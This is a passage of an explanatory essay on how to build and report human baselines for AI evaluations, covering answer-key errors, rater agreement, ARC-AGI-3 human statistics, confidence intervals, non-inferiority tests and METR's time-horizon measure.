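Supervision doesn't help if people refuse to take part. METR (2026), an evaluation group, had this problem when it tried to repeat a trial of how AI tools affect software developers' speed. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first.

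| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the second trial suggests that AI saved a modest amount of time, but both intervals are consistent with no effect. In February 2026, METR explained why it didn't trust these figures. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Each of these tasks would have shown a 90% time saving, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful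 than it is.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing developers and tasks, and that the lower pay contributed. Because both changed at once, METR can't separate their effects in this trial.

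METR believes the true time saving is probably larger than the second trial's estimates. It also thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. For future studies, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

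This is a problem for unaided human baselines in any profession that has come to rely on AI. The people who still agree to work without it may be the ones who gain least from it, so their results may not represent how their colleagues would perform unaided.

### Unaided and AI-assisted baselines

One response is to let the baseliners use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices or answering bank customers. The builder must learn what the business needs by questioning a simulated client, who reveals details only when asked. Two human baseliners attempted each task, with a flexible four-hour limit. They could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with the Claude Opus 4.8 model.

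Srivastava and colleagues compared these attempts with agents that Opus 4.8 had built alone. Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored 0.58 out of 1 and the model 0.54. Almost all of that difference comes from the invoice task, on which the people averaged 0.99 and the model 0.72, and the model's scores on it varied widely between attempts. On the other six tasks, both averaged about 0.51.

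The conditions didn't match fully, and the differences don't all favour the same side. The model's averages include only builds that produced a working agent, which helps the model. But it had three hours instead of four, and it ran in the benchmark's own harness. The newer Opus 5 scored about 14 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness under similar settings, so some of the human lead could come from the software.

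People did clearly add something when questioning the client. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone and 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models. An AI-assisted baseline can measure what a person adds to the model, but not how well the same people would have done without AI or whether the model has overtaken them.

The benefits office may need both kinds of baseline. If its caseworkers already use an AI assistant every day, the director should let them use it in the test, because the new system would replace caseworkers who have that help. But if they will review the system's decisions, the office also needs to know how accurate they are without the assistant. An assistant built on the same model as the system may make the same mistakes, so a caseworker who relies on it could approve a wrong refusal.

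## Establishing the right answer when experts disagree

The invented benefits office had a perfect answer key, but a real office would have to make its own by having senior staff decide the sampled claims again. Those staff will sometimes make mistakes or disagree. Accuracy figures for people and machines measure only agreement with the key, so mistakes in the key distort both.

### Four ways to make an answer key

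The cheapest way to establish the right answer is to use one expert's judgement. That expert's mistakes and habits then count as correct, and nobody can tell from the data where they are. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 sets of eye images used to test AI devices. Of these sets, 17% were labelled by one grader, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number of graders wasn't reported for the rest.

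A majority vote removes mistakes that only one rater makes. If three caseworkers each err on 6% of claims, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only about 1%. But if all three learned the same outdated rule about savings, they will all vote for the wrong answer. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) likewise notes that majority votes by medical experts can still contain errors.

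Adjudication settles disagreements through another expert or a discussion. The result depends on what the adjudicator can see. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists worked from full charts and X-rays, and a third settled the seven cases they couldn't agree on. For data-protection reasons, the third saw only the written summaries given to the language models, so the disputed cases were decided on less information than the rest.

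Adjudicators can also miss errors in cases they are never asked to review. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an AI system for detecting blood clots in the lungs. If the system and the radiologist's report agreed, the study treated their shared answer as correct. Experts reviewed only the disagreements, and they could see the AI's output. A patient whose clot both had missed was therefore counted as healthy, which made both look more sensitive than they were.

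The fourth kind of key is a later outcome, such as a biopsy or a tribunal ruling. It is usually the best, because it doesn't depend on the judgement being tested. But it can still be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a tissue sample can miss the disease. A later outcome may also exist for only some cases. The benefits office learns about wrong refusals when claimants win appeals, but it doesn't learn about wrong approvals this way, because people who were approved have no reason to appeal.

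A key can also be accurate about something other than what the test is meant to measure. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses keys that experts make from the same X-ray the AI system reads. Such a key can show how well the system finds what experts see on an X-ray, but not how well it finds diseased teeth. Likewise, if senior staff make their key only by rereading the claim form, it can't show that the form was false.

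### What a wrong key does to the scores

Take a yes-or-no task on which the key is right with probability k and the system with probability s. The system matches the key when both are right, or when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

sk + (1 − s)(1 − k).

With k = 0.95 and s = 0.99, this comes to 94.1%. For 10,000 claims, the expected numbers are:

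| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,405 | 495 |
| System wrong | 95 | 5 |

The office would count 590 errors by the system, but 495 of them would be errors in the key. A perfect system would score 95% against the same key.

A less accurate person can score higher by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answer key. Suppose a caseworker trained by that person gets 600 claims wrong, including 400 of the 500 that the key gets wrong. The caseworker's answers then differ from the key on 300 claims, 200 where only the caseworker is wrong and 100 where only the key is wrong, so their measured accuracy is 97%. The caseworker makes six times as many errors as the system but scores almost three points higher.

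If the office knows k, it can solve the formula for s:

s = (measured accuracy − (1 − k)) / (2k − 1).

For the system, this correctly gives 99%. For the caseworker it gives 102%, which is impossible and shows that the errors are not independent. Usually, dependent errors don't produce an impossible result. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which the key is 90% accurate. A perfect classifier scores 90% against it, and so does one that is only 80% accurate, if it repeats all the key's mistakes and makes as many of its own. Resnick and colleagues think it is generally unsafe to assume that people's and machines' errors are unrelated.

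Without that assumption, the office can only set limits on the true accuracy, which can differ from the measured accuracy by at most the key's error rate, here five points. The system's true accuracy is then between 89.1% and 99.1%, and the caseworker's is at least 92%, so the office can't tell from the scores which is better. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also derived upper and lower bounds for errors that aren't independent.

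An office can test its key-writers on cases with known answers to learn how accurate they are. Key-writers may be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses separate rates for the share of right answers a key-writer accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers they accept (b). If the key-writer accepts a share r of all answers, the true share of right answers is (r − b) / (a − b).

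*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used 30 control images with known answers to test a person who checked labels in image datasets. The checker never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If such a checker accepts 90% of a dataset's labels, the estimated share of correct labels is (0.90 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or 86%, so about 14% are wrong rather than the 10% the checker rejected. However, the 29% appears to be 4 labels out of 14, which has a Wilson interval of 12% to 55%. The share of wrong labels could therefore be anywhere from about 11% to 22%.

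### When the system is better than the key

Errors in the answer key matter most when systems are very accurate, because the key may then be wrong more often than the system. Spam filters reached this point early. Cormack and Kołcz found in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users or outside adjudicators were wrong more often than the best filters.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. Each answer was a number or expression that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, working in the Codex harness with web access, solved 49 of them.

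Astra's score was lower at first. When the researchers looked at the answers they had marked wrong and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in several of the specialists' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. An automated check also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the answer key now accepts the alternatives that the models used.

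Rechecking only the answers marked wrong tends to raise a system's score, because it misses cases where the system gave the same wrong answer as the answer key. This is a serious problem on yes-or-no tasks but a smaller one here, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same long number. But some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the errors may not all be independent.

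In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six existing benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the same quantity appeared in the answer key as √6P/18.

On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. They had reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. The original score equals about 95 right answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions, so dropping questions is enough to explain the whole rise. The correction is fair if the dropped questions really were faulty, but it depends entirely on the auditors'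 judgement.

Their result on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, is stronger evidence. The auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of its 70 challenges. Before they changed any wording, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.6% on those 56, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set.

The corrections can be large for other models too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight models on a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, and their scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average. Anyone comparing people with machines should recheck both sides' rejected answers in the same way, because rechecking only the system's answers leaves the human baseline too low. Preferably, the experts should not know whose answers they are checking.

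### What agreement between raters shows

Without a trusted key, researchers often report how well raters agree. Suppose two caseworkers each read the same 100 claims and flag 10 as suspicious:

| | Second flags | Second doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First flags | 5 | 5 |
| First doesn't flag | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 claims. Two people who each flagged 10% at random would also agree often: both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of claims, and neither would flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure that *Beyond kappa* sets out, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

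κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both caseworkers had flagged half the claims and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. When one answer is very common, kappa can be low even though agreement is high, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox.

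*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the criticism that kappa is calculated as if raters were always guessing. The caseworkers may agree on the 85 ordinary claims because they recognise ordinary claims, and kappa makes no allowance for that. The low value still points to a real problem, since they agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them flagged. The full table shows this better than either the 90% agreement rate or the kappa of 0.44.

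Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. Two caseworkers who apply the same wrong rule have a kappa of 1. Low agreement is more informative, because if there is a single correct answer, raters who contradict each other can't both be right.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on human accuracy from how often raters agree. Suppose two raters are equally accurate, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. If each is right with probability a, both are right, and therefore agree, at least a² of the time. Raters who agree on 90% of cases can therefore be at most √0.90, or about 95%, accurate.

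Xu and colleagues also use the model's agreement with the raters' combined answer as a lower limit on its accuracy. A model that matches the combined answer 97% of the time would then be better than the average rater. They used this method to conclude that some models were probably already superhuman at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. But the lower limit assumes that, where the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. This assumption is weakest for models trained on similar people's labels, which may well have learned their mistakes, and these are the models that people most want to certify.

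### Estimating error rates without a key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate both the right answers and each rater's error rates from the raters' answers alone. They developed it for patient records. In outline, which *DAiSEE* (2016) follows for labels on video clips, the method has four steps:

1. Make a provisional key from the raters' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with this key to estimate how often they make each kind of error.
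3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. For each possible answer, one multiplies its overall frequency by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did if that answer were right. Suppose that 10% of claims are ineligible. Rater A flags 90% of ineligible claims and 2% of eligible ones, while B and C each flag 60% of ineligible claims and 20% of eligible ones. If only A flags a claim, the calculation is:

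- ineligible: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144
- eligible: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0115

The probability that the claim is ineligible is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0115), or 56%, although two of the three raters passed it. If B and C flag a claim and A doesn't, the probability is only 9%. When the method estimates the error rates again, the first claim counts as 56% of an ineligible claim and 44% of an eligible one.

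*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error. The method needs enough raters to estimate its unknowns. Two raters' yes-or-no votes can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of ineligible claims. With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

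The method also assumes that the raters' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed, an assumption that *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls key. If B and C learned the same wrong rule, the method counts their agreement as evidence that they are right, and may rate A, who knows the correct rule, as the unreliable one. Adding raters doesn't help if they all had the same training. A small sample of claims with reliably known answers would reveal the problem.

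### Questions with no single right answer

On some questions, such as whether a joke is funny or a comment is offensive, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found benchmark questions that had no stable single best answer but were scored as if they did.

Before choosing a method, Resnick and colleagues ask whether there is an objective answer and whether an error does the same harm in obvious and borderline cases. A missed tumour harms the patient equally in either case, so scorers should use the real diagnosis, at least for a sample. If no real diagnosis is available, Resnick and colleagues find no panel size that reliably substitutes for it, and using a larger panel can even put two classifiers in the wrong order.

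If there is no objective answer, one recommendation is to score the classifier against one rater at a time and average the scores. Suppose 60% of people find each comment in a set offensive, and a classifier labels them all offensive. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Against the majority vote of three people, it scores 65%, and against that of a very large panel, nearly 100%. Scoring against the majority hides the 40% of people who disagree with each label.

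When experts disagree, a score of 60% may be close to the best possible, so it needs a human baseline. Resnick and colleagues provide one with survey equivalence, which they now call rater equivalence. It expresses a classifier's performance as the number of human raters whose combined answers would perform equally well. The researcher sets one rater's answers aside and measures how well the classifier predicts them. The researcher then measures how well the same answers are predicted by one other rater, by two combined, and by three combined. After averaging over many choices of raters, the researcher finds the panel size that matches the classifier. A result of 1.96 means the classifier performs as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of items and one on the rest.

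The number of raters needed to match a prediction method varies widely. A classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted as well as 4.24 raters, and calibrating its probabilities raised that to 7.63. A classifier for the credibility of news events did worse than a single rater, at 0.48. Reddit votes on pairs of images, often hundreds or thousands per image, predicted people's preferences about as well as 2.39 raters.

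These figures depend on how well the researcher combines the human answers. Resnick and colleagues learn from the data what each pattern of answers predicts. If two positive answers and one negative are followed by another positive 90% of the time, the panel predicts 90%. When they used the raw share of votes instead, Reddit's figure rose from 2.39 to 11.41. The votes were the same, but the panel's predictions were worse because they were overconfident. A high rater equivalence can therefore result from combining the human answers badly.

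The measure also treats raters as interchangeable. If liberals and conservatives judge political comments differently, a classifier can be equivalent to many raters from one group but only a few from the other. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating a separate figure for each group.

### Replacing a rater with a model

Researchers increasingly want to let a language model do the rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test whether the model is as good as one more person. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining raters.

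Suppose that, over 100 items, the model agrees better with the other raters on 12, the person agrees better on 15, and they tie on 73. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as the person on 85% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. Because models are cheaper, the test allows the model to be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts. The model beats a rater if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin, after a correction for testing several raters. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

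In this example, the shortfall is 0.03, which is significantly below 0.20 but not significantly below 0.10, so the same model would beat an expert but not a crowdworker. The margin reflects what human raters cost, and anyone reading that a model "passed" needs to know which margin the researchers used.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with at least one of the prompting methods tried. These were older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones don't pass everywhere either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. The new version replaces one of several human answers per item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations,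 or 95 with the best prompt for each.

Both tests measure how closely a model agrees with human raters, not whether it is right. In the 2025 test, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score, and one that is right where most people are wrong loses the comparison with them. These tests therefore suit matters of opinion and tasks where the raters' shared judgement is good enough. They can't show that a model is more accurate than the people it would replace.

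A model can also pass the test by matching most people while misjudging what a minority thinks. For studies where differences between groups matter, Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group. Every item then needs at least three raters from each group, which could be expensive for small groups.

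## Turning human attempts into a reference score

With a trusted answer key, the benefits office can mark every caseworker's decisions. The director wants one human score to compare with the system's, but the same marked claims can produce several. The office could use the average caseworker's score, the median or the best. It could also calculate the share of caseworkers the system beats, or count a claim as solvable by people if any caseworker got it right.

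The ARC Prize Foundation has published detailed human results for its reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, and they show how far apart such figures can be. The test consists of 135 small games, called environments, each with a series of levels on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

### How people can solve both 42% and 100%

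ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the sessions that produced the human results, with 458 members of the public taking part. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a count of 486 people, who together tried 414 candidate environments. Participants spent 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each environment, which they had not seen before. They received about $130, plus $5 for every environment they solved by completing all its levels.

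The foundation has released the results for 25 public environments. People played these 342 times and solved them 145 times. Those numbers support at least four different summaries:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of plays that solved the environment | 42% |
| Average of the 25 environments' success rates | 45% |
| Environments that more than half of their players solved | 6 of 25 (24%) |
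| Environments that at least two players solved | 25 of 25 (100%) |

The first two figures differ because one fairly hard environment had 54 players, only 15 of whom solved it, which lowers the pooled figure.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments is based on the last row. The foundation included an environment in the test only if at least two people had solved it, so the figure had to be 100%. It combines different people's results, since participants got through only about nine environments in a session.

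This bar is low. If each of ten people has a 42% chance of solving an environment, the probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.58¹⁰ − 10 × 0.42 × 0.58⁹ = 0.96.

If an environment passes when at least two of ten players solve it, one that only 10% of people can solve would pass 26% of the time, and developers could revise the environments that fail and test them again. The result also depends on how many people try. If 5% of people can solve an environment, the chance that at least two succeed is 9% with ten players but 76% with 54.

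The rule shows that an environment is possible for people without special training, which is worth knowing before blaming a model for failing it. But it doesn't measure how well people usually do.

The previous version of the test had the same problem. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the leaderboard listed humans at 100%, although the average participant had solved about 53% or less of the tasks used to score AI systems. The 98% listed for the first version was a score that one person actually achieved. The post also cites an independent study of that version, in which crowdworkers averaged 64% on a set of public tasks. Ten workers attempted each task, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

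### Which player sets the baseline

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't only record whether an AI system completes a level. It also compares the number of actions the system took with the number a person needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% instead of 50%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%.) Later levels count more towards the environment's score, which can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

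The score then depends on whose actions go into the numerator. Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 10, 12, 20, 30 and 78 actions. An AI system finishes it in 40.

| Human reference | Actions | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 10 | 6% |
| Second-best player | 12 | 9% |
| Median of those who finished | 20 | 25% |
| Mean of those who finished | 30 | 56% |

The system's score varies ninefold across the four references, although its performance is the same. None of the references accounts for the five people who didn't finish. If those five count as doing worse than the system, it outperformed six of the ten players, even though its official score would be 25%.

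ARC-AGI-3 first used the second-best player as its baseline, then switched to the median player in April 2026. ARC Prize gave luck as the reason. In at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess could make the lowest action count impossible however well they played afterwards. A baseline set by the second-best player therefore favored those who had guessed right. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't reach 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

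Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. AI systems probably gained so little because they completed few levels at the time, and an unfinished level scores zero under either baseline. A system that finished levels inefficiently would have gained much more, as in the example, where the score rose from 9% to 25%.

The switch changed nothing on levels that two or three people finished, because the rule then picks the second-best of them as the median. This was the case on the final level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public environments.

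The median is also taken only over those who finished, which the documentation calls "typical proficient human performance". That standard is well above the typical participant's performance. In the public environment ar25, five of ten players completed all eight levels, and the others completed seven, six, six, five and none. Under the scoring rule, these ten people could have averaged at most 74%, however efficiently they played.

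momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the metric defines humans as 100% without examining how many people solve an environment or whether their average score is anywhere near that. The criticism is correct, but momom2 goes too far in calling the launch comparison "basically p-hacking". The foundation published its rules, and the best model scored 0.5% at launch. With a gap that large, any reasonable human statistic would have put people far ahead.

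### When a model passes the baseline

By September 2026 the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. At maximum effort in the adapter, it scored 98.6%. It took fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

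ARC Prize reports both scores because they are useful for different comparisons. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The adapter seems closer to the conditions people had, since the participants could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from a different harness than Sol's, which was measured in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had itself published the mismatched comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading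 model had passed the first level in the official harness.

Several models are now at or near the maximum. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the 100% comes from a provider adapter. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model in the standard setup.

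At scores this high, the score doesn't show how far ahead the models are. A system reaches the 115% limit on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and gets no further credit for using half as many. Most attempts by ordinary participants failed, even in the public environments, which the foundation made easier than the private ones it uses to score models. Setting a model's 100% beside "humans solve 100%" therefore wrongly suggests a tie with people in general. The choice of statistic, which exaggerated the human lead in March, now understates the lead of the best models.

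### How precise a human average is

The average score of any small group is uncertain. Suppose 20 experts take a test and average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average is 10 / √20, or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±5 points, so a model that scores 73% has not clearly beaten the average expert. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points would take about 64 experts.

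The interval describes the average score, not the range of individual experts' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one expert in six scores above 80%, so a model that clearly beats the average may still score lower than many experts.

A best-attempt baseline like TasteVal's also tends to rise as more people take part. If scores follow the same bell curve, the best of three experts would score about 78% on average and the best of 20 about 89%.

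### Variation in people and in questions

The ±5 points account only for the choice of experts, not the choice of questions. Medical imaging researchers have to allow for both, since radiologists differ in skill and scans differ in difficulty. They often use a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several radiologists read the same scans. To test an AI system by itself, researchers have it read those scans too. To test whether it helps radiologists, they have each radiologist read the scans with and without it, usually weeks apart so that nobody remembers the cases.

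Because every reader sees every case, the analysis can separate the sources of variation. For P people and Q questions, the squared standard error of the human average is

s²(people) / P + s²(questions) / Q + s²(rest) / (P × Q).

The first s is the spread in people's ability, the second is the spread in the questions' difficulty, and the third covers everything else, such as one expert happening to know one answer. In the example, suppose the 20 experts answer 50 questions and the three spreads are 8.5, 25 and 37.5 points. These values produce the 10-point standard deviation in the experts' scores and a standard error of 4.2 points, so the interval is about ±8 points instead of ±5. Doubling the number of experts would narrow it only to ±7.6, while doubling the number of questions would narrow it to ±6.4.

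The ARC-AGI-3 results show the same effect. If all 342 plays were independent, the 42% success rate would have an interval from 37% to 48%. But success rates ranged from 14% in one environment to 100% in another. Treating each environment as one observation gives an average of 45%, with an interval from 37% to 53%. Each participant also played only some of the environments, so a low success rate can mean a hard environment or a weak group of players.

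### Comparing on the same cases

Testing people and machines on the same cases, or pairing, removes some of this uncertainty. Suppose the benefits office has the system and its caseworkers decide the same 500 claims, with one caseworker per claim. The system gets 20 wrong and the caseworkers 30. If these were two separate samples, the difference of 2 points would have an interval of about ±2.7 points, and could easily be chance. Pairing lets the office see which claims each side got wrong:

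| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 465 | 15 |
| System wrong | 5 | 15 |

On 480 claims, both were right or both were wrong, so these claims don't show which is more accurate. The system was right on 15 of the other 20 and wrong on 5. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The interval for the difference shrinks to about ±1.7 points, so the office has some evidence that the system is better.

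Pairing narrows the interval here because the system and the caseworkers got many of the same claims wrong. If their errors had hardly overlapped, the interval would have stayed close to ±2.7 points. The calculation ignores differences between caseworkers, which matter most if only a few of them decided the claims.

### Showing that a system is no worse

Often the director only needs the system to be no worse than people. A finding of "no significant difference" can't establish that, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two things. Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in translation defined parity as the absence of a significant difference.

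A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the system. Before collecting data, the office decides how much worse than the human baseline the system may perform. It accepts the system only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point of extra errors. If a study finds identical error rates with an interval of ±3 points, the difference isn't significant, but the system fails the test because it might be three points worse. With ten times as many claims, the interval would be about ±0.95 points and the system would pass. A very large study could find that the system makes between 0.2 and 0.8 points more errors, and the system would pass even though it is measurably worse.

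The office therefore needs to explain why the consequences of its margin are acceptable. At 10,000 claims a month, a margin of one percentage point allows 100 additional wrong decisions each month. If the office chooses the margin after seeing the results, it can make almost any system pass.

### What to report

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that a surprising number of tests presented as measures of human-like performance have no human data behind them. It recommends using people's actual responses as the reference for such tests. The human judgements it collected on a group of common benchmarks often differed from the supposedly correct labels. Agreement came close to high only on a set of simple ethical questions, where it was 88%.

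Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should describe the people tested and report representative statistics for the model, such as the mean and maximum, with the uncertainty and number of runs. They should include results under alternative conditions, as ARC Prize does by reporting both harnesses. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison. They should also state what result would have counted against their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. Registering the choice of human statistic in advance would help too, since a developer who has seen the results can pick whichever reference makes the model look best.

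Practice in a neighbouring field is far from this. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers in which people judged long AI-written texts, all from major language-technology conferences. They looked for 20 reporting items, of which they expected 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. The median paper reported seven. They counted an item as reported if the paper gave any information about it, so reporting is probably worse than this figure suggests.

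Among the papers, 23% didn't report how many people did the judging, and the median among the rest was three. Sixty-five percent gave no information about the platform used to recruit judges, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence.

None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size. A power analysis calculates, before a study begins, how many people or items the study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. With the spread of 10 points from the earlier example, a study would need about 34 experts for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between their true average and a fixed score. A study with 20 experts, as in the example, would often miss such a difference.

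In these papers, people judged AI output rather than doing a task themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to human baselines. In both kinds of study, though, a reader can't calculate an interval without the number of people and the spread of their scores.

Publishing every individual result makes the choice of statistic less important, because readers can calculate whichever one they prefer. ARC Prize has released step-by-step recordings of all 342 plays of its public environments. The release doesn't include the private environments, which ARC Prize uses to score the models.

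## Using human working time as a scale

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and GPQA can't be compared directly, because each score describes only its own test. METR puts different tasks on one scale by measuring how long skilled people need to complete them. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

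### From human times to a horizon

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take people a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

METR times people first. Suppose three people complete a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after five. METR drops the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the others, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve of its success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

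p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
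|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

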